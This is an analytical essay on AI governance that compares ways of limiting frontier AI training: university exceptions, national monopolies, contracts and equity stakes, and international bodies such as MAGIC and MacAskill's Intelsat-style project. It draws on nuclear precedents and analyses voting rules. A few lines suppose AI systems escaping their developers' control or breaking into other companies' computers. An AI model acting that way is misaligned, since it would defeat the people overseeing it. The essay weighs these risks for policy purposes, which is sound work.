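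Academic AI research already takes money from industry. Hao and colleagues found corporate funding in 29% of the papers that stated their type of funding, though few papers did. Frontier training could deepen this dependence, because the quickest source of chips would be the clusters of companies like Google and xAI. The university would then be storing its weights in buildings run by developers that the law had just excluded from frontier training. Baldi wants industry to share costs, hardware and data with his academic project, which makes sense if companies are free to keep training their own models but fits poorly with a policy based on the premise that they can't be trusted with frontier AI.

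### The precedent of research reactors

Universities already operate some dangerous equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses about two dozen university reactors, and undergraduates at Reed College in Oregon qualify as operators. The Department of Energy supplies university reactors with fuel and takes it back after use. Since 1986 the commission has required universities to replace highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, once a suitable substitute exists. So a state can let students work with hazardous technology while controlling the most dangerous material.

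But university reactors are small. The most powerful one in the United States, at the University of Missouri, produces 10 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 for a large commercial reactor. A university exception for frontier AI would instead give universities the largest and least understood AI systems in the world. Unlike reactors, these systems can also be copied onto a hard drive. Many university reactors use fuel that slows the reaction as it heats up, but nobody knows how to build an equally dependable safeguard into an AI model.

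The precedent better supports a more modest rule, such as a general limit of 10^24 FLOP with a licence that lets universities go up to 10^25. That would keep projects like Apertus legal and give researchers fairly capable models to study. But it would not allow frontier training, so it wouldn't meet Baldi's wish for academics to build the strongest systems.

### A consortium under another name

A state-funded consortium built Apertus, and a training run 74 times larger would need one even more. Baldi likewise thinks small groups of elite universities with budgets of $10 million to $100 million would fall short by a factor of at least 100. He calls for a national or international centre costing more than $100 billion over time, with hundreds of permanent staff and thousands of participating academic laboratories.

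Koukoulopoulos also wants a public institution rather than a university project. Researchers would get free basic access to its AI systems and could apply for more computing power. He suggests that Canada and the European Union build it together, since Canada has committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years and the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres. He accepts that public AI "cannot prevent private companies from pursuing scientific results".

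Europeans have debated similar plans. According to Science|Business, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a shared AI facility for academics, but critics said it was too narrow and too dispersed and lacked a concrete budget. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a network of European AI laboratories complains that the Commission's initiatives lack what made CERN succeed, including a founding treaty and purely public funding. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost of a serious European laboratory at €30–35 billion over its first three years.

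At that price, the university option is mostly a proposal for a state laboratory with academic staff. Academic control could still matter, because scientists might choose the research programme and tenure could protect those who objected to a training run. But a government that paid for 300,000 chips would expect a say in their use and could end the project by withdrawing the money. Advocates of the university exception would have to explain which decisions the government should give up and why it would agree.

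## What would a government monopoly look like?

A government that paid for frontier training might also run it and forbid everyone else from doing it. It could build its own laboratory or take over the existing companies. It could also form a partnership with the companies and give that partnership priority access to the best chips. Or it could ban civilian frontier training while its armed forces and intelligence agencies continued theirs.

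| Design | Who owns the weights? | Who employs the researchers? | What may companies still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | The state | The state, or a contractor that runs the laboratory | Train models below the limit, and sell the state's models if it lets them |
| Nationalised companies | Companies that the state owns or controls | The same companies | Nationalised companies train on the state's orders; the rest stay below the limit |
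| Partnership with first claim on chips | The partnership, perhaps along with licensed companies | Mostly the companies that join | Whatever they can manage with older chips |
| Ban on civilian frontier AI | The armed forces, intelligence agencies or their contractors | The state or its contractors | Train frontier models for the state and weaker ones for everyone else |

The designs would differ less in practice than on paper, because even a state laboratory would probably depend on staff and data centres from OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals.

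### Contracts instead of a takeover

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known description of a government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks a private company can't protect its model weights from a determined foreign state, and that elected governments should command anything as powerful as superintelligence. He also imagines researchers finding ambiguous warning signs in a model just as reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He doesn't trust a startup to decide, in that situation, whether to delay the next training run by three months.

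He doesn't expect literal nationalisation. The companies might sign defence contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for the chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials. After the dangerous period, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

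Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would own the weights or whether an American company that refused to merge could keep training models. If it could, his Project would be the largest developer in the country but not a monopoly.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI and cloud companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the work top priority for supplies. It did not propose to stop anyone from training AI. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners a few months later, neither Congress nor the Trump administration had much interest in regulating the industry.

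Contracts could still produce a monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If a government project used those powers to claim all the computing power suitable for frontier training, nobody else could train frontier models. The effect would be close to nationalisation, although the companies would keep their owners and no law would forbid them to train.

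### First claim on the best chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gentler way to use the chip supply, through a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. Because the companies would already have bought the current generation of chips, the members would order the next generation in advance and use it to train and extensively test a single frontier model.

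The partnership could sell access to this model centrally, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and offer it to their own customers. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster, and then decide every year or two whether to build the next one.

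The monopoly would be the final step. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership before anyone else, and perhaps only to the partnership for a time. Other developers could buy each generation once the partnership had moved on to the next. Belfield says explicitly that this would not ban private frontier training. Companies could join the partnership, build on its models, or train smaller ones of their own.

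This would be a partial pause without a prohibition, and it would not fully stop companies from developing frontier AI. They already own most of the world's AI chips, and the plan wouldn't take those away. Training methods would also keep improving, so a company with a large stock of older chips could keep producing better models for some time. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would be much less compelling if training methods became far more efficient, or if developers learned to spread one training run across many sites.

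The United States would make the decisions. Its allies could object or leave, but Belfield doubts that Washington would accept being outvoted. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and receive limited access to the technology. The allies would have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control much of the chip supply chain and could threaten to start their own project.

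Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects from first to third on seven criteria. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. The national project ranks first only on security, and last on avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and preventing misuse. Belfield doesn't total the ranks, but they add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, with lower being better. The ranks are one author's judgements, and weighting the criteria equally is arbitrary. Still, Belfield advocates heavy state involvement, and his ranks don't place a purely national project clearly above a private one.

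### A ban for civilians only

A ban on civilian frontier training would exempt military AI, as some proposals to regulate AI do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an international organisation that would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI met common standards. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. The scheme would exclude military AI, which makes agreement easier because no state has to show inspectors its weapons programmes. It would let companies train frontier models under supervision, whereas a civilian ban would forbid them to train such models at all.

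A government monopoly would be difficult because armies buy their AI from companies with civilian customers. Anthropic was the first company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*. Under a civilian ban, the Pentagon would have to build its own laboratory or pay companies to train models for it. If it paid companies, the same people might train much the same models in the same buildings, and taxpayers would have to replace the money that civilian customers now provide.

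A civilian ban would also stop a company from training a frontier model for drug discovery while letting the state train one for weapons. This makes sense if the main worry is that criminals will misuse publicly sold models, but much less sense if the worry is that developers will lose control of their own systems. A military laboratory could also lose control of its system, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice the warning signs.

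### The Atomic Energy Act

The US government has monopolised a dangerous technology before. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the Atomic Energy Commission. Five civilians appointed by the president led the commission, which took over the wartime Manhattan Project in January 1947.

The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and almost all the plants that made it. Companies could mine uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it. The Act let universities and companies own small research facilities that could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exemption worked much like a compute threshold. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

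Most of the researchers worked for a university or a company, though, and the government owned what they produced. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory under contract, General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge. An AI monopoly could work the same way, with Google or OpenAI employing the researchers and the state owning the weights. Aschenbrenner notes that companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by comparison his Project would leave private companies an unusually large role.

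The Act's secrecy rules went further than its ownership rules. They applied to "restricted data", which included nearly everything about making weapons, producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. Unlike ordinary government secrets, restricted data didn't need an official to classify it. It was secret from the moment somebody thought of it until the commission released it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. The Act also cut Britain and Canada off from this information, although both had contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project.

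A similar rule for AI would have to cover training methods and would be much harder to enforce. In 1946, nearly all the Americans who understood nuclear weapons had worked for the government. Today, thousands of people in private companies and foreign universities know how to train large models, and they can explain many improvements in a few pages each.

Congress let private firms into the nuclear industry in 1954, after eight years of government monopoly. A new Atomic Energy Act allowed them to own and operate reactors with a licence from the commission, although the government kept its monopoly on weapons and owned the fuel until 1964. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952, and both countries were now building nuclear power stations. President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly states, and American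 manufacturers and utilities wanted the business.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and regulate it at the same time. Critics thought it was too lenient with the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. A government that trained frontier AI and also judged whether its own models were safe would face the same conflict.

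An AI monopoly would start from a weaker position than the atomic one did. The government had paid for the atomic industry, so in 1946 it had no private owners to displace. Plutonium is also scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. AI chips are scarce and hard to make too, which is why most designs try to control them, but model weights can be copied.

### What the US government did in 2026

The US government became much more involved with AI companies in 2026, but it didn't take any of them over. Its harshest dispute was with Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. A senior official told Copp and Duncan that if Anthropic didn't agree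 by that Friday, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the Pentagon.

That 1950 law lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, offer loans to increase production, and set up voluntary agreements with industry, according to the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies share the results of safety tests. But Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the AP that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

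The Act is also a poor tool for nationalisation. It originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman when he seized steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to own OpenAI would therefore need a new law or a willing seller. Belfield expected in 2024 that buying the leading companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. By autumn 2026 OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

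In the end the government dropped Anthropic as a supplier instead of commandeering it. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the decision (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and its freedom to train. It is still unclear whether the courts would let a president compel a developer to hand over a model.

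In June Trump said the government might also take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One idea was a Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and Senator Sanders wanted to go further (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). By early July, news organisations were reporting that OpenAI had offered the government a stake, while Anthropic had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). CoinGape puts the stake OpenAI discussed at 5%, which would be worth $70 billion at the valuation it was seeking. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, have all publicly discussed the possibility of nationalisation.

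A small stake would not give the state much control. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no board seat. A golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, would be more useful for safety. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to have such a veto over AI companies when public safety is at risk. A government with a golden share could block a training run without owning the rest of the company.

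On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones don't limit who may train models or how much computation they may use.

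The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was given 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is less of a national project than its name suggests, and it will not operate as a research laboratory (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Its charter covers ways to improve the response to hacks and other incidents under existing legal powers (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). Clayton had already rejected a pause. He compared the government's job to its early policy on aviation, when it promoted flying and safety together (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

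State control through contracts, ownership stakes and orders is usually called soft nationalisation. By the end of 2026, the United States had tried or discussed all three methods. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the US government would become heavily involved, but there was still no public sign of a merged laboratory, and every company that had been training frontier models could legally continue.

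### Would the state do it well?

In 2026, supporters of public ownership worried about private power as well as accidents. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, complains that leaving AI to companies puts military and intelligence matters beyond democratic oversight.

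Kim offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford tried to buy a set of government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down and later set up the Authority, a public corporation, to develop the region's power. Kim reports that advocates want a similar public role in computing, electricity and data. The Authority is a good precedent for public involvement but not for a monopoly, because private utilities went on generating most of the country's electricity.

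Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution prompts calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he thinks the country should reject those calls this time too. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that governments seldom need to own a technology to benefit from it. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but the state buys all of these from private suppliers and still keeps its military advantage. This is a good reply to the claim that military importance alone requires nationalisation. It doesn't answer the argument from accidents, because an AI system, unlike a steel mill, could break into another company's computers.

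Aschenbrenner gives some of the best evidence against his own position. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he says it was with the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. When British officials concluded in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the American committee ignored their report for months. Once the full programme began in December 1941, though, it produced a working weapon in less than four years, with a world war on and almost unlimited money.

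Recent experience is less encouraging. Belfield notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending, and that the government has had little practice in recent decades at running large nationalised projects. Security rules would also make hiring harder. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, submit to checks on their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Many of the best researchers are foreign citizens who might not get clearance. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, also warns that it would not be easy.

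A government that owns shares in AI companies would also have a conflict of interest. The federal government held stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, says the administration acted without approval from Congress and compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. A government with $70 billion in OpenAI shares, for example, would lose money when it delayed a model for safety reasons, so it would have the same incentive that a partial pause is supposed to remove.

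### One country's monopoly and another's

A national monopoly would end the race between American companies but not the one with China. Those who wanted more state involvement in 2024 and 2026 often wanted it to win that race. The US-China commission used the word "racing" in its recommendation. Clayton defended his new task force by saying "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

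Aschenbrenner argues that a monopoly would still help because competing companies can't easily slow down together, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The safety benefit depends on how large the lead is and whether the project's leaders would be willing to use it this way. Clayton's remarks suggest that they might not be.

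*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that predictions like his help bring about the danger they describe. If Americans treat AI as a weapon their country must get first, Chinese leaders have more reason to do the same. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring example, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

Belfield thinks a country that couldn't win the AI race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalation. A purely national project would alarm it most, because one leader could secretly decide to use the new AI in a surprise attack. An allied project would be somewhat less frightening, since the US government would need the support of several other governments and companies. Belfield would also give rivals some evidence about the project's training runs and edited results of its safety tests. He would not let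 China join, because he considers the risk of theft too high.

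## How would a single international body work?

Supporters of letting only one international body do frontier training often call that body a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory, but the phrase has two meanings. Koukoulopoulos and the Centre for Future Generations want a shared public laboratory that would work alongside private ones. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose the same in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, citing CERN as a precedent. In *Taking control*, which he first wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Miotti (2025) uses the phrase for a laboratory that would replace the private ones.

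Only Miotti's version is a partial pause. A shared laboratory with no ban attached would add a developer to the frontier and remove none.

### MAGIC

Miotti's laboratory is MAGIC, which he had proposed earlier in 2023 with Hausenloy and Dennis. Under their proposal, it would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states.

The body's exclusive right to train frontier AI would depend on the compute threshold and the checks by cloud providers. To make the ban last, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud.

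MAGIC would match existing models safely before going further, which in 2023 would have meant starting at the level of GPT-4. Its researchers would look for designs that are equally capable but that people can understand and keep within known limits. Until they succeeded, nobody would train anything more capable, so MAGIC would amount to a total pause for its first years. This is much more cautious than the phrase "only one body may train" suggests.

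For security, Hausenloy and colleagues want a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore, cut off from the internet. Scientists would know only their own part of the work, submit to monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not take a similar job elsewhere after leaving.

Sharing the benefits is meant to make the arrangement acceptable to everyone barred from training frontier AI. MAGIC would start with narrow scientific problems, such as extending AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems, and the profits from them, would come later, and only if the consortium judged the systems safe.

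Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence that safer designs exist, and they expect such designs to perform worse than ordinary ones. They worry that one laboratory would produce fewer ideas than many, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative, though it would be less secure. They also think secrets would be harder to keep if many countries were included, so they propose that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the research. Most members would then be enforcing a monopoly for a laboratory they couldn't look inside.

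The largest gap is political, and the paper leaves it open on purpose. It doesn't discuss whether states would agree to such a ban or what laws would enforce it, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few others could start with national bans. It proposes no voting rule, budget or procedure for choosing the director.

*Taking control* proposes that MAGIC set the threshold above which only it may train models. Companies training somewhat smaller models would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low. MAGIC would also run an emergency system for halting training and withdrawing models, with regular drills. Miotti suggests that governments practise by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

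A single body that both trained frontier AI and regulated it would have a conflict of interest. It would decide how much computation its potential rivals could use, and it would judge the safety of its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict until Congress split it up. A separate inspectorate would be an obvious improvement.

Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed the treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but none has. He has also shifted his emphasis, and in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) he argues for a prohibition.

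### A ban first and a laboratory later

The change was already visible in *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded. It has three phases:

- In the first, countries pass laws strict enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- In the second, they build international institutions so that the ban survives rivalry between states.
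- In the third, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that stays under human control.

The plan's international laboratory is called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. It would do safety research under the protection of the ban, so it would have much less freedom than a developer that just holds the only licence. One reader, commenting on *A Narrow Path*, described the core idea as a Manhattan Project for intelligence combined with a ban on competitors. The reader thought the industry might accept it more easily if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions as companies do. That would raise money but also bring back the commercial pressure that the laboratory was meant to be free of.

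The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a less restrictive arrangement that sorts AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed. The main difficulty would be deciding which level a system belongs to before anyone has built it.

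### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress that he doesn't plan to pursue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. But he gives specific numbers, so readers can check whether the design would work.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders of the AI version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to chipmaking, because he thinks that would improve the chances of China joining. China,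 Taiwan and other countries could become ordinary members later, and very large companies could buy shares.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop models that the project would own. One of today's developers might therefore continue much the same work for a new customer, while its competitors had to stop. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to a shutdown switch for the data centres.

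MacAskill's plan for the first few years is almost the opposite of MAGIC's. MAGIC would match existing models and then wait for proof of safety. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise manage, to put the project far enough ahead that it could slow down at the most dangerous moments. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result and thinks the extra control is worth it. The risk is that the members might not slow down when the time came, in which case the project would have brought the danger forward without any benefit.

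A single international body would also be very expensive, though estimates of training costs vary widely. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year, which would make it about $38 billion in 2030. Their figure excludes staff, but that can't explain a 26-fold difference.

Even under the prohibition, a company could keep training very strong models for some time after its government had joined. The draft treaty attached to the note would bar members from training models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's threshold and twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The project could also approve larger runs if inspectors were satisfied that the developer wasn't giving the model any meaningful ability to automate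 AI research.

Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%. The eight founders other than the United States would average 1.9% each, so New Zealand, with about five million people, might well hold more. The founders would pay for their shares and India would not, but this is still a meagre offer to a country being asked to give up frontier AI. MacAskill acknowledges that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions.

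### Who would win the votes?

Whether a single country could control the body depends on the voting rule. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% together. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and other governments and private investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights and deciding what values to train into it. For these, the main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

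Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. The United States and the other founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If one founder with an average holding dropped out, the rest would need votes from non-founders. The United States could block any major decision alone, because everyone else combined has only 48%. Any four of the other founders could also block one, because only five founders would be left in favour. Four average founders hold just 7.5% of the equity, so on paper this is a real check on American power.

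But companies that buy equity get no votes, and MacAskill doesn't say what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If they simply disappear, everyone else's share of the vote goes up. When n% of the equity carries no vote, the American share is

52 ÷ (100 − n)

This reaches two-thirds when n is 22. Private investors could buy up to 23%.

| Equity that carries no vote | US share of votes | US and the other eight founders |
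|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% |
| The 23% on sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| The 23% on sale and the 10% set aside for countries in good standing | 77.6% | 100% |

The second row wouldn't require companies to buy everything. It would also apply on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, unless somebody could vote the unsold shares. The third row is possible because the note is unclear about whether countries that never joined could vote with the equity they were given.

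In the last two rows the United States has two-thirds of the votes, and only the rule about founders stops it from deciding alone. The draft treaty leaves that rule out and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so in those cases the United States could pick the contractor, deploy the model, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty without a vote from any other country. This looks like an oversight, since MacAskill says he wants meaningful constraints on American power. Putting the rule back would be an easy fix, but the constraint would then depend on one clause that American negotiators would have a strong reason to remove.

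Neither list of major decisions includes starting or stopping a training run. The members would adopt a general policy on safe scaling by a two-thirds vote. Within that policy, a simple majority would presumably be enough to decide when to train and when to wait, so the United States could decide alone. It is strange to leave this decision to a simple majority when the project's main selling point is the ability to slow down.

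### MacAskill's comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill compares his project with the three alternatives he considers most likely.

| Alternative | What an international project would do better | What it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Restrain any one country, gain legitimacy, share benefits formally, perhaps have a longer lead | Move more slowly, make more mistakes, keep secrets less well |
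| Regulated companies | End the race more reliably, leave time for safety work, protect the weights | Concentrate power, reduce innovation |
| A UN project | Get agreed at all, concede less to authoritarian states, avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy, be less likely to include China |

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers an international project, but its footnotes describe doubts that have grown since the note was first written. According to the footnotes, it now seems more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment because their customers want it. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. The note also acknowledges that the United States might refuse to let other countries hold shutdown switches.

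An international body's advantage over a purely American project is weaker than it appears in the table, because it depends on the voting rule. If the United States could make every important decision alone, its allies would be paying for an American project. They might still have influence because they could stop supplying chipmaking equipment, but they already have that influence without an international body.

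China is the more serious problem. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition can't easily provide verification or legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and these may not be in countries that trust one another. The paper points out that nuclear-age treaties and inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. A ban agreed among nine friendly countries would restrain OpenAI and Google but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, and if China joined, it wouldn't have a founder's vote.

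An American-led project might also provoke China. If it announced training runs ten times larger than anyone else's, it would be hard to present as anything but a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing for AGI could be overtaken, trigger a war, or help create systems that nobody controls. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it.

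A UN project would at least include China. But according to UN Today, multilateral processes need consensus among states with competing interests, while AI advances in months, and a binding global regime is not imminent. By 2026, the UN had only a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to create an exclusive international body once before. In 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government on how to control atomic energy, and its report contains nearly all the reasoning behind MAGIC. The committee concluded that inspections alone would fail, because the same mines and plants can serve reactors or bombs, and inspectors would always be guessing at a government's intentions. If only an international authority could lawfully do the dangerous work, inspectors wouldn't have to guess, because anyone else found enriching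 uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff knew what to look for.

Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

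The Soviet Union objected to the order of events and wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before agreeing on controls. Under the plan, it would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons until the controls were complete. It also refused to surrender its veto to an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a comfortable majority. The Americans wouldn't give up their only bombs in return for a promise. Each government had good reason to distrust the other, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

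An AI treaty would run into the same question of who stops first. American companies lead, so an exclusive body dominated by the United States would ask China to stop while the United States kept its models and its majority in the body. MAGIC would handle this somewhat better, because it would start by matching existing models, and the Americans would have to give up their lead at the same time as everyone else. The two countries are also more evenly matched than the powers were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and they may find it easier to bargain if both have something to give up. But each would have to believe that the other had really stopped, and Soviet agents had been inside the Manhattan Project throughout.

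### Intelsat and CERN

Intelsat shows that states can quickly agree to share a strategic technology on unequal terms. It launched its first satellite within a year of its founding. MacAskill likes it partly because it began with a small group. Comsat, an American company created by Congress, managed the system and at first held about 61% of the votes.

Important decisions at Intelsat needed enough votes to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 percentage points. Comsat, the American member, therefore always had to persuade someone else, however large its share grew relative to the others. In MacAskill's draft treaty, companies hold shares without votes, which could give the United States complete control. The same rule would remove that danger. The 1964 agreements were also temporary, as his would be. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40%, so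 American dominance shrank with time.

Intelsat is a much less convincing precedent for a monopoly. The Soviet Union stayed out and organised a rival system, Intersputnik. Intelsat's members could set up separate international systems after consulting it about the economic and technical harm these might cause. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing American systems were in the national interest, and a private company launched one four years later. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. Countries also had more reason to cooperate on satellites than they would on AI. An international phone call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States needed partners for its satellites to be useful, whereas a country can train and use an AI model on its own.

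CERN is even less like an exclusive body. Each member has one vote in its governing council, and richer countries pay more. Its convention, which the twelve founding members signed in 1953, forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. MAGIC would have to keep many of its results secret, and every government would regard frontier AI as relevant to its armed forces.

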